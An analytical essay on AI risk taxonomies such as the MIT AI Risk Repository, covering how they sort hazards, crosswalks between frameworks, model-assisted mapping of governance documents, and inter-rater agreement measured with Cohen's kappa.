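# AI risk taxonomies in governance: their uses and their limits as evidence

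## What an AI risk taxonomy is

An AI risk taxonomy is a set of named, defined categories for sorting the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm, with rules for what belongs in each. Developers use these taxonomies to plan tests, and regulators base legal duties on them. Most are recent. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gathered 74 documents on the subject, all but five of which appeared after 2020. It also found that documents used the same word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, could refer to a model leaking its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. A shared list with written definitions is the obvious remedy for this confusion, though people often expect it to do more than that.

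### Naming a hazard, estimating a risk, recording an incident

A chatbot can reveal personal data, for example by giving a private individual's phone number to someone who asked for a pharmacy's. Several words that people treat as near-synonyms in everyday speech refer to different things in this case.

Harm is the damage itself. In *Name it to tame it*, the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is a possible source of harm, whether or not harm follows. Risk is how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, for stated people in a stated setting. An incident is an event in which, by someone's account, an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Some definitions, including some legal ones, also include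 near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Evidence is any observation that should make a reader more or less confident in a particular claim. For instance, a record of one leaked number is good evidence that the chatbot can leak numbers, but very poor evidence of how often it does.

Slattery and colleagues include a category in their taxonomy for "AI systems that memorize and leak sensitive personal data". The category tells a tester what to look for, but anybody could write it without testing a product.

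Estimating the risk takes more work. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 categories, including privacy. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. The 272 experts rated the severity only of risks they knew something about. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. The lowest level for privacy is no breach or a contained breach of basic data, the middle level is a breach of identifiable data affecting up to a million people, and the highest is a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. A single hazard name therefore covers everything from a nuisance to a catastrophe, and the experts had to estimate how likely each level was.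 Saeri and colleagues state that the resulting figures summarize what experts believe and are not measured frequencies.

Recording an incident is different again. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, a news report from November 2026, a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because two chatbots had given his number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. If the report is accurate, this happened to one man, and it would rank at the lowest or second-lowest level on the Delphi study's scale. The incident doesn't show how many other people have had the same problem, and experts were still investigating the cause.

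Some useful evidence is none of these three things. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) audited the web interfaces of 42 chatbot platforms and found that 21 leaked conversation titles to third-party trackers, while nine leaked users' prompts word for word. This is strong evidence that a hazard was present on those sites, although the audit did not estimate the probability of harm or record a particular victim. The fault also differs from the one in the engineer's case, because tracking scripts on the web page leaked the data and the language model need not have malfunctioned. A reviewer might well file both cases under "privacy" anyway.

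Sources use "hazard" and "risk" differently, which causes confusion. The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is closer to a near miss than to a source of harm. Slattery and colleagues define AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. That definition requires no probability, so most entries in their "risk" repository are hazards in the stricter sense of sources of harm. Nobody estimated these risks to arrive at the repository's total of 1,725, though a newcomer may assume somebody did.

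### What different taxonomies sort

Some taxonomies classify risks by how the harm arises, for example whether a person or an AI system causes it and whether it is intentional.

Other taxonomies sort harms by the damage done and leave open how it came about. Analysts can use the harm framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, to describe who or what an AI incident hurt, and how. AILuminate, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule) from the industry consortium MLCommons, organizes its test prompts for chatbots by twelve hazards, including privacy.

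Security engineers usually want to know which part of a system is weak. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from a non-profit community of software security specialists, ranks ten weaknesses in programs built on large language models. The 2025 edition ranks prompt injection first, in which crafted text makes a model depart from its instructions, and disclosure of sensitive information second. A less familiar scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures records, for each incident, what the system was for, which technology it used and what technically went wrong.

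Lawyers and regulators sort risks by the legal duties attached to them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It names four systemic risks that signatories with the most capable models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Researchers can also sort the legal texts. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Repository, describes a project that classified over 1,000 governance documents by risk, industry sector, legislative status and other attributes.

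Many lists mix these kinds. The Generative AI Profile of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which pairs twelve risks with suggested actions for managing them, includes both harms, such as privacy violations, and properties of systems, such as a tendency to state falsehoods confidently. A case can also be classified under more than one taxonomy. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows three in use on one public collection of incident reports: CSET's taxonomy; Goals, Methods, and Failures; and the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The case of the engineer's phone number could have a correct label from each.

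### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The MIT AI Risk Repository was created by Slattery, Saeri and their colleagues, most of them at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. It is a good example because it is a taxonomy built from other taxonomies, and because the team documented their method.

The team began in April 2024 by searching an academic database and seven preprint servers for documents that proposed a classification of AI risks. These searches, along with citation searches and expert suggestions, produced 17,288 records. The team screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from reviewers' decisions to help judge when further screening was no longer worthwhile. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43, and have since added another 31 on recommendations from experts and the public. They copied the risk categories and subcategories from these documents word for word and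 noted the page for each.

The team then sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis. In this method, researchers try to sort entries with a published framework, change the framework where entries do not fit, and repeat. The team applied the method twice because some of the documents they had collected covered how risks come about and others covered the resulting damage.

For causes they started from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of pathways to dangerous AI. The result, the Causal Taxonomy, has three variables:

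- Entity: whether a human or an AI system causes the risk by a decision or action.
- Intent: whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing: whether the risk arises before or after deployment.

Each variable also has an "Other" level for cases that are mixed or unclear. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* entry defines deployment as the point when end users, and not just developers, are using the product. The engineer's case is easy to classify as AI, unintentional and post-deployment. The tracking scripts are harder to classify because people installed them on purpose but may not have expected them to send out conversation titles along with everything else.

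In the 2026 repository, 42% of risks are attributed to AI and 38% to humans. In 2024, the shares were 51% and 34%, according to an interview Slattery gave to MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy. The shares describe which risks writers chose to cover, and the team had added documents since 2024, so the lower share for AI does not show that AI had become less to blame.

To classify harms, the team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas. Entries about AI system failures, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance did not fit these areas, so the team rebuilt the taxonomy into seven domains with 24 subdomains.

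| Domain | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
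| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits; increased inequality and decline in employment quality; economic and cultural devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency or interpretability; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

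The Domain Taxonomy mixes harms, such as environmental harm, with properties of systems, such as lack of transparency, and categories closer to causes, such as governance failure. The domains also overlap. For example, AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, and in such cases the coders chose the single most relevant category. On average, the documents they reviewed touched on only eight of the 24 subdomains, and none touched on more than 20.

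The taxonomy's subdomains and their numbers vary by version. In the 2026 article, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, reverses these numbers. The AI Incident Database still uses an older set of 23 subdomains that lacks multi-agent risks. Anyone preparing a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's categories to another's, would do well to match names and dates and ignore the numbers.

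The repository has grown quickly. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, the version that preceded the journal article, counted 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) lists 13 frameworks added in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine more in December 2025, bringing the total to 74. The 2026 article puts the number of risks at 1,725, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* still gives an older total of more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks. The risk totals count entries in documents, so they can rise without anyone identifying a new risk. For example, two documents that each warn of privacy leaks contribute two entries.

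Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact. A single reviewer coded each entry, consulting the team where needed, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders could use the categories to sort new risks reliably. The team left out documents in languages other than English and taxonomies confined to one sector, so a narrower list may be more useful to a hospital worried about diagnostic errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the repository, asks people not to present its datasets as legal, safety or investment advice. It keeps separate resources on which risks exist, which matter most and which harms people have reported.

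Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, which seems sensible, since a checklist reminds people of what they might otherwise forget. They also make a stronger claim, that organizations can "demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant subdomain". But a company can write a paragraph about every subdomain without having tested anything, so whether the documentation demonstrates diligence depends on the work behind it.

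### Seven claims that people rest on a taxonomy

Steps of this size are common. People start from a category and arrive at a conclusion about a product, an event or a decision, often without noticing that they have changed the subject. The conclusions come in seven main forms, and for the chatbot that reveals personal data they run as follows:

1. Classified alike: different reviewers who read about the engineer's phone number would put it in the same category.
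2. Covered: the developer has dealt with privacy leaks, because its risk document mentions them or its test plan includes them.
3. Safe: the chatbot passed the privacy tests, so it will not give out people's data.
4. Happened: a database lists the leak as an incident, so it took place as described and the AI system was responsible.
5. Frequent or urgent: privacy has many entries or many incidents, so leaks must be common, or must come first in the queue for money and attention.
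6. Certified: the developer has described its product in the taxonomy's terms, and a buyer takes this to mean that an independent body has checked it against stated requirements.
7. Acceptable here: a particular clinic may put this particular chatbot, with its own settings and its own patient records, in front of its own patients.

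## How a shared vocabulary helps evaluators and reviewers

A taxonomy can be useful even if it supports none of these seven conclusions. In everyday use, it is more like an index. Evaluators, who test AI systems, use it to plan their work, and reviewers, who judge the evidence, use it to find what they need in the material evaluators send them.

### From a list to a test plan

The simplest use of a shared list of risks is to remind people of ones they might miss. A team building a chatbot for a pharmacy will probably think of wrong dosages, but may forget that one customer's details could appear in another customer's conversation. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, argues that many AI applications share a baseline set of risks, so a common list helps an organization identify at least some of its own. But which risks a list brings to mind depends on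 who wrote it. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, merged lists from MIT, NIST and IBM for the AI governance company Credo AI. They found that academic lists covered harms to society well but often left out business problems such as dependence on outside suppliers, while industry lists covered security and performance well but paid less attention to society. A company that works from one list would benefit from checking it against another.

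A list also lets a team divide up the testing, provided its categories match the jobs testers do. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) follow this principle in the 70 subcategories of *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*. Their company, Eticas, sells AI audits, an interest they disclose. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different methods, and merge two risks if testers would always examine them together. Bias is therefore divided into several jobs. Someone with demographic data compares outcomes across groups, someone else reads outputs for stereotypes, and monitoring for feedback loops continues for as long as the system runs. A typical audit covers ten to thirty subcategories.

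The level below subcategories lists mechanisms, the different ways one risk can occur. For leaks of personal data, these include disclosure, in which the model reveals something a user typed in; memorization, in which it repeats something from its training data; and contamination, in which data passes between customers of the same service. A manager can assign each mechanism to a different tester, which avoids disputes over who is responsible for "privacy".

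A shared vocabulary helps reviewers compare reports from different vendors. Suppose one vendor writes about "training-data extraction" and another about "memorization". A reviewer who knows the field will see that the two passages are related, but a hospital's purchasing officer may not. If both vendors attach the same identifier, the officer can find the relevant pages in each report. Eticas gives each concept it publishes a permanent web address for this purpose. When it widened "PII (personally identifiable information) leakage" into "sensitive information leakage", it redirected the old address to the new one. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) develops machine-readable vocabularies with a similar aim, because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a lot of risk information and share it with the authorities.

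Two results can share an identifier without being comparable. One vendor may have only asked the model for a phone number, while the other spent a week trying to extract it. The identifier helps the officer find the relevant pages, but the officer still has to compare how the vendors ran their tests.

Organizations can also pool what they know about incidents. A single hospital might see one leak a year, too few to learn much from, but a shared collection can hold similar cases from many places. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that many general-purpose taxonomies arose from the need to annotate such collections. AIAAIC, a public repository of more than 2,200 AI incidents reported in the media, labels its entries by sector, technology, purpose and impact. Pooling works only if contributors count the same things. For example, CSET's harm framework separates harm that occurred from harm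 that reasonably could have occurred. A contributor who ignored this distinction would add possible injuries to a count of actual ones.

Finally, a list makes some gaps visible. The Eticas entry for leaks of personal data lists tests for disclosure and memorization but has an empty slot for contamination between customers, which the auditors have no test for. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also checked their own taxonomy for gaps by looking for a counterpart to each of the twelve risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile. Seven had a direct counterpart, four had a partial one, and intellectual property had none. If they had started from their own categories, they would have missed intellectual property, because it was not on their list. Neither approach would have found a risk missing from both lists.

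### A crosswalk for leaked personal data

People build crosswalks between the lists because nobody expects all these organizations to adopt the same one. Galdon Clavell and colleagues matched PII leakage to entries in seven frameworks and labeled each match.

| Framework | Matching entry | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | Control A.6, "Prevent PII leakage" | Exact |
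| MIT AI Risk Repository | Privacy subdomain | Exact |
| AIR 2024, a list of risks drawn from regulations and company policies | PII clause | Exact |
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Revealing personal information in output | Exact |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | Data privacy | Close |
| Data Privacy Vocabulary, from a community group at the web standards body W3C | Unauthorised data disclosure | Close |
| EU AI Act | Article 15(5), on confidentiality attacks | Narrow |

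The labels are defined in SKOS, a web standard for linking vocabularies. W3C's *SKOS Reference* defines an exact match as two concepts that people can, with a high degree of confidence, use interchangeably across a wide range of information retrieval applications. Someone looking for material on one concept can therefore search under the other. If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, then A also exactly matches C.

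Two concepts are a close match if they are similar enough to use interchangeably in some applications. Because small differences add up, two concepts that each closely match a third may not closely match each other. For example, NIST's "data privacy" and the Data Privacy Vocabulary's "unauthorised data disclosure" each closely match PII leakage, but data privacy is a broad area that can include using personal data without permission, even when nothing is disclosed.

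A narrow match means that the second concept is narrower than the first. Here, confidentiality attacks would be one kind of PII leakage among several. A reader may infer that evidence about such attacks bears on PII leakage, but cannot infer the reverse. In the Spanish engineer's case, as far as the news report shows, the people who received that number were only looking for a pharmacy, and nobody was attacking the chatbots. A report of such accidental leaks would belong under PII leakage but give a regulator no information about resistance to attackers. The Act's article also belongs to a set of requirements for high-risk AI systems, which an ordinary chatbot may not be, and the label does not show that condition. Even "narrow" may overstate the match, because an attacker who extracts trade secrets has breached confidentiality without touching personal data. The two concepts arguably overlap,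 with neither containing the other.

Some of the exact matches look doubtful too. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reproduces MIT's definition of the subdomain, which also covers the loss of confidential intellectual property and AI systems that infer private information about people. A model that correctly guesses from a shopping list that someone is pregnant has leaked nothing, but it still falls within MIT's category, so "broad" would have been a better label for the match than "exact".

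AIUC-1's entry raises a different problem because it is a control, which is something an organization does, rather than a risk. Elsewhere in their paper, Galdon Clavell and colleagues reasonably decline to equate a risk with an ISO requirement to conduct an impact assessment, because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. The same reasoning would rule out an exact match with "Prevent PII leakage". Since exact matches chain, the two labels together also imply that AIUC-1's control is interchangeable with MIT's entire privacy category, which I doubt anyone at either organization believes.

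The mappings come from manual review, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call them tentative, but they do label the matches. One version of Eticas's taxonomy site publishes the mappings without those labels. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists six counterparts in other catalogs for its entry on sensitive information disclosure, *CCC.GenAI.TH03*, and gives each a strength of 0, presumably as a placeholder. In both cases, readers can tell that a link exists but not what they can infer from it.

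Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that one mapping in their crosswalk "discharges evidence against all seven regimes at the conceptual level". A mapping shows that two documents discuss the same matter. It doesn't show that one privacy test satisfies seven sets of rules, though a buyer could easily read it that way because "discharges" usually refers to obligations. The mapping also stays the same whatever a test finds. In the paper's example, a model disclosed email addresses in 0% to 84% of trials, depending on how hard the testers pushed, and all seven labels would be identical at either figure.

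Most of the seven frameworks, including the MIT AI Risk Repository, set no requirements to meet. Galdon Clavell and colleagues place only the EU AI Act and AIUC-1 in the tier they use for compliance. Perhaps "at the conceptual level" means only that an auditor can file one finding under seven headings, which is true and saves work but is a much smaller claim.

Eisenberg and colleagues are more careful on this point. Their framework links laws and risks to 42 controls, but they leave it to other mechanisms to determine whether a company has complied. In one of their examples, New York City's Local Law 144 maps to a general control on fairness testing, but the law specifically requires a calculation of disparate impact, a measure of how outcomes differ between groups. A company could test fairness in some other way, satisfy the general control and still break the law. The framework can lead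 a compliance officer to the right law, but the officer still has to read the law to find out exactly what it requires.

### Mapping a thousand governance documents

Once many documents share one set of categories, researchers can ask what the whole collection covers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET did this with AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and other documents about AI. In the pilot, the MIT AI Risk Repository team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. The model has since classified more than 1,000 documents. The 24 risk subdomains alone required over 24,000 judgments, and few teams could make that many by hand.

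For each subdomain, the model gives a document one of three scores. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, without specific measures. A 3, or "good coverage", means it describes explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most widely covered subdomains are security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. AI welfare comes last, just behind multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. Hung and colleagues give exact counts for the 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted, that were active between January 2020 and January 2026. A selection:

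| Subdomain | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 73 |
| Governance failure | 267 | 107 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 72 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
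| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Almost three-quarters of the documents that mention privacy do so only briefly. Nobody could have learned this by reading a few prominent laws.

Because the Delphi study had used the same 24 subdomains, Hung and colleagues could also compare what experts worry about with what federal documents discuss. For finance and insurance, the experts' median rating was "extremely vulnerable" in 17 of the 24 subdomains, yet fewer than 30% of the documents in each of the seven risk domains mentioned the sector. This is a good reason to look more closely at finance, but it doesn't show that the sector lacks protection. AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, and finance has many such laws. Hung and colleagues give the same caution.

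The weak point is the model that rates the documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, it tends to credit documents with covering a risk when they only use the language of governance. This affected the "Governance failure" subdomain most. In the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the results, the team disowned the subdomain's high ranking because the model had misunderstood the category. The rubric that Hung and colleagues print addresses this by excluding descriptions of oversight arrangements unless the document explains how those arrangements might fail. The subdomain still came second in their counts, and it is hard to know how much of that reflects real coverage. According to the Initiative's *AI Governance* page, a systematic validation study is still under way.

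The appendix to Hung and colleagues' paper also swaps two definitions, putting the one for cyberattacks and weapons under the heading for fraud and vice versa. These are the two subdomains whose numbers differ between versions of the taxonomy. This may be only a printing error, but if the model received the definitions in that form, the counts for the two risks could also be swapped.

With a rater like this, large differences are more reliable than small ones. A few misread documents could not raise the count for multi-agent risks from 9 to 332, but they could easily reverse the order of governance failure (267 documents) and robustness (261).

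### Why loose categories can work

Sociologists of science have explained how categories this loose can still be useful. *Institutional Ecology, "Translations" and Boundary Objects* (1989), by Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer, examined the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his theories about evolution and the environment. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife before it vanished. Amateur collectors enjoyed the work, and trappers did it for money.

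These people worked together without ever agreeing on what the museum was for. They only had to agree on how to preserve an animal and what to write down about where and when they had caught it. Star and Griesemer called such specimens, maps and standard forms "boundary objects". A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way and stable enough for all of them to recognize it as the same thing. Groups define it loosely when they work together and more strictly when they work on their own.

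A category such as "privacy" can work in the same way. A lawyer connects it to a duty under data protection law, a security engineer to a set of attacks, and a product manager to an item on a launch checklist. Each uses a stricter meaning in their own work, but the loose meaning is enough for all three to meet and discuss the same leak. This would explain why Eticas can publish a general definition of a risk and leave other auditors to add their own tests. The museum is only one case, though, and it doesn't prove that any particular AI taxonomy coordinates people well.

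In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined the costs of classification systems, including the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors, statisticians and insurers use for different purposes. They argued that every classification makes some things easy to see and others hard to see, and that people stop noticing the choices behind it once it becomes routine. For example, a researcher who counted incidents with the AI Incident Database's older copy of the MIT taxonomy would find none under multi-agent risks, however many had occurred.

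### When a shared word hides a disagreement

Loosely defined terms help people cooperate, but the people using them may not notice that they disagree. For example, Leone de Castris found that the leading frameworks take two approaches to defining "risk" itself. ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, two international standards on managing AI, define it as the effect of uncertainty on an organization's objectives, an effect that can be good or bad. The EU AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm to individuals and society.

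Suppose a company and a regulator both rate the risk of leaked phone numbers. The company expects a few complaints that will cost it little, so it writes "low". The regulator thinks about the people who will get calls from strangers for months, and writes "high". It would be worse if both wrote "medium" for unrelated reasons, because they would wrongly think they agreed. A shared form with a box marked "risk" would add to the misunderstanding, because it doesn't specify who is at risk.

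The usual reply is that taxonomies come with written definitions, which people can test on boundary cases (those near the edge of a category). If the company and the regulator had read each other's definitions, they would have seen the problem at once. For the privacy category, a team might try three cases: the engineer's phone number, the web trackers that sent chatbot users' prompts to third parties, and the model that guesses a pregnancy from a shopping list. Everyone will probably accept the first. Someone who thinks of privacy as a property of the model may reject the second, and someone who thinks of it as keeping secrets may reject the third. The team can then see where they disagree and write a rule.

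The rule for "governance failure" excludes a law that sets up an oversight board unless the law also describes how oversight could fail. Without the rule, someone reading quickly could put the law in that category. Some groups go further and negotiate a common text. For example, Golpayegani and colleagues merged their AI vocabularies into the Data Privacy Vocabulary through a consensus process in the W3C community group that maintains it.

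This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it depends on people doing the work.

Definitions reveal differences in meaning only if people read them, and a crosswalk makes them easier to skip because its appeal is that people don't have to read both documents. Definitions also contain words that need interpreting, such as "sensitive" in MIT's privacy subdomain, so two careful people can read the same definition and still put the same case in different categories. The only way to find out how often this happens is to have both people categorize the same cases.

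## Whether different people classify the same case alike

To test whether people classify cases alike, researchers have them label the same cases without seeing each other's labels, then compare the results. The test matters because most uses of a shared list assume that people apply it in the same way. Suppose one analyst files the chatbot sites' tracking scripts under "privacy" and another files them under "security vulnerabilities". Someone who searches a database for privacy cases will miss the tracking cases that the second analyst labeled. If the second analyst takes over the database in June, privacy incidents will seem to fall that month, although nothing has changed on the web.

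### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two people chose the same category. This can make them look better than they are, because two people who labeled at random would still agree sometimes, and they would agree often if both used one category most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agreed. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each rater used each category as often as they actually did, but chose without regard to the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative if the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

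Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents into "privacy" and "other", and each puts 80 of them in "privacy":

| | Rater B: privacy | Rater B: other |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: privacy | 70 | 10 |
| Rater A: other | 10 | 10 |

The two raters agree on 70 + 10 = 80 incidents, so Pₒ is 0.80. By chance, both would choose "privacy" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of incidents and "other" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so Pₑ is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. If each rater had split the incidents evenly between the categories, Pₑ would have been 0.50, and the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.60.

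The table also shows that both raters chose "other" for only 10 of the 30 incidents that at least one of them put there. This is a concern for anyone studying the "other" incidents, despite the 80% agreement.

Many researchers call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". These terms are only a convention, and they don't reflect how serious a wrong label would be.

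### Three recent measurements

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search incident databases as part of a method for estimating trends in harm. The model decided whether each incident matched a precise question, such as one about injuries involving self-driving cars. To check the model's decisions, three people labeled a sample of incidents for the car question and four labeled a sample for a chatbot question. Average kappa between pairs of people was 0.56 for cars and 0.68 for chatbots. Between the model and a person, it was 0.69 for cars and 0.81 for chatbots.

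The model agreed with people somewhat better than people agreed with one another. But the comparison rests on few pairs, since three raters make only three pairs and four make six, and Mengesha and colleagues call the exercise a sanity check. One pairing of the model with a person had a perfect score of 1, and they suspect that labels may have leaked during the rating.

Their more detailed results show what people disagreed about. For chatbots, people agreed well about whether the harm in question had occurred (0.87) but much less about whether the incident involved the right subject (0.51). A team with results like these would know to rewrite the part of its definition that covers the subject.

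The second study classified responses to AI incidents, such as lawsuits, refunds and product withdrawals, rather than risks, but applying its categories poses much the same problem. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently assigned up to five of 32 subcategories to each of 300 records. Treating each subcategory as a separate yes-or-no decision and pooling the results gave a kappa of 0.76, but the annotators chose exactly the same set of labels for only 81 records.

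The subcategory with the lowest kappa was "Conflict of Interest Protections", at 0.17. The annotators agreed about it on 97% of records, but only because neither of them applied it to 290 of the 300. At least one of them applied it to each of the other ten, and both did so for just one. Both applied "Environmental Impact Management" to the same ten records and no others, for a kappa of 1. Ten records are too few to estimate either kappa precisely, but the overall kappa of 0.76 clearly doesn't hold for every category, so anyone relying on a particular category should look for its own kappa.

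The team gave these annotators the names of the subcategories and some general guidance, but not the rules it had written for borderline cases. People with the full rules might have agreed more often.

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, had a language model sort 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. For each of 60 posts, two researchers then judged whether all, some or none of the model's labels were correct. They agreed on 43 posts (71.7%). Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.309 by kappa but 0.645 by Gwet's AC1.

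The two statistics differ in how they estimate chance agreement. The researchers judged most of the labels correct, and kappa assumes that two people who both give one answer most of the time will often agree by chance. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 59% under kappa and about 20% under AC1. In another of the study's checks, the researchers agreed on 12 of 14 labels, but kappa was exactly zero because one of them had given the same answer all 14 times. The zero is defensible, since that researcher's answers showed no ability to tell good labels from bad ones, but it doesn't mean that the two researchers disagreed a lot.

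The three studies' results are not directly comparable because they measured different things. Mengesha and colleagues' raters decided whether an incident matched a question. Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators started from a blank form and picked from 32 labels. Rowe and colleagues' researchers checked labels that a model had already chosen, and people may accept a plausible label that they would not have picked themselves. Popchanovska and colleagues also deliberately included enough records from rare subcategories. A different mix of cases would have changed chance agreement, and therefore kappa, even with equally careful annotators. A fair comparison would have the same people classify the same cases under each taxonomy, which none of these studies attempted.

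Comparisons without numbers are even harder to interpret. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a project that uses a language model to rate the harm in each case in the AI Incident Database. According to the project, the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. The article with the details is still forthcoming, so readers can't yet tell whether those experts agreed closely or hardly at all.

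### Why people disagree

Suppose a few days before an election, a fake video shows a candidate saying she has dropped out and asking her supporters to donate to a medical fund. The fund belongs to the person who made the video. Judging by their names, at least three MIT subdomains fit this case: false or misleading information, because voters believe something untrue; disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, because the video could swing the election; and fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, because donors lose money.

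Rowe and colleagues found the same overlap when they matched their taxonomy to MIT's. They linked their deepfake category to both false information and fraud, and their political disinformation category to both false information and influence at scale. Careful rules reduce this overlap, but they are hard to get right. Popchanovska and colleagues have a rule that a regulator's fine counts as legal enforcement, while financial remedies cover other payments. Yet in their worked example, they give both labels to a $10 million fine from a data protection authority.

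Overlap between categories causes more disagreement when coders may choose only one label. Two coders can then agree on every fact about the video and still label it differently, because one thinks the election matters most and the other thinks the money does. People sometimes choose only one label even when the rules allow several. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, studied how people and language models label conversations for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime. The coders were supposed to consider each category separately, but some people labeled a conversation only under a related category, such as financial harm, when it also met the definition of nonviolent crime.

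When people can give a case several labels, they don't have to choose just one, but they then differ over how many to use. In the study of incident responses, two annotators labeled the same records, and one assigned 1,083 labels while the other assigned 1,265.

Coders can also disagree because one labels by cause and the other by consequence. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), which sorts AI failures into six classes, includes incidents in which a model invented legal advice or citations. The cause was hallucination and the consequence was legal liability, and each has its own class. Both annotators labeled these incidents by consequence, and they agreed on all 20 incidents in the sample, for a kappa of 1. The paper treats this as strong evidence that its classes are unambiguous. But two people who agree 86% of the time in the long run would have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. Without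 a written rule for choosing between cause and consequence, another pair might just as reasonably have labeled by cause. A simple remedy is to record the two in separate fields. For the deepfake, a coder could enter "a person deliberately made a fake video" as the cause and "misled voters, defrauded donors" as the consequence.

Some disagreements arise because reports lack detail, and better definitions can't fix those. An article written on the day the video appeared might not mention who made it or whether anyone had sent money. Coders will then choose influence if they suspect a rival campaign, or fraud if they suspect a swindler. Popchanovska and colleagues used only one article for each incident. Rowe and colleagues found that many Reddit posts were too vague to show even who had been using the AI tool.

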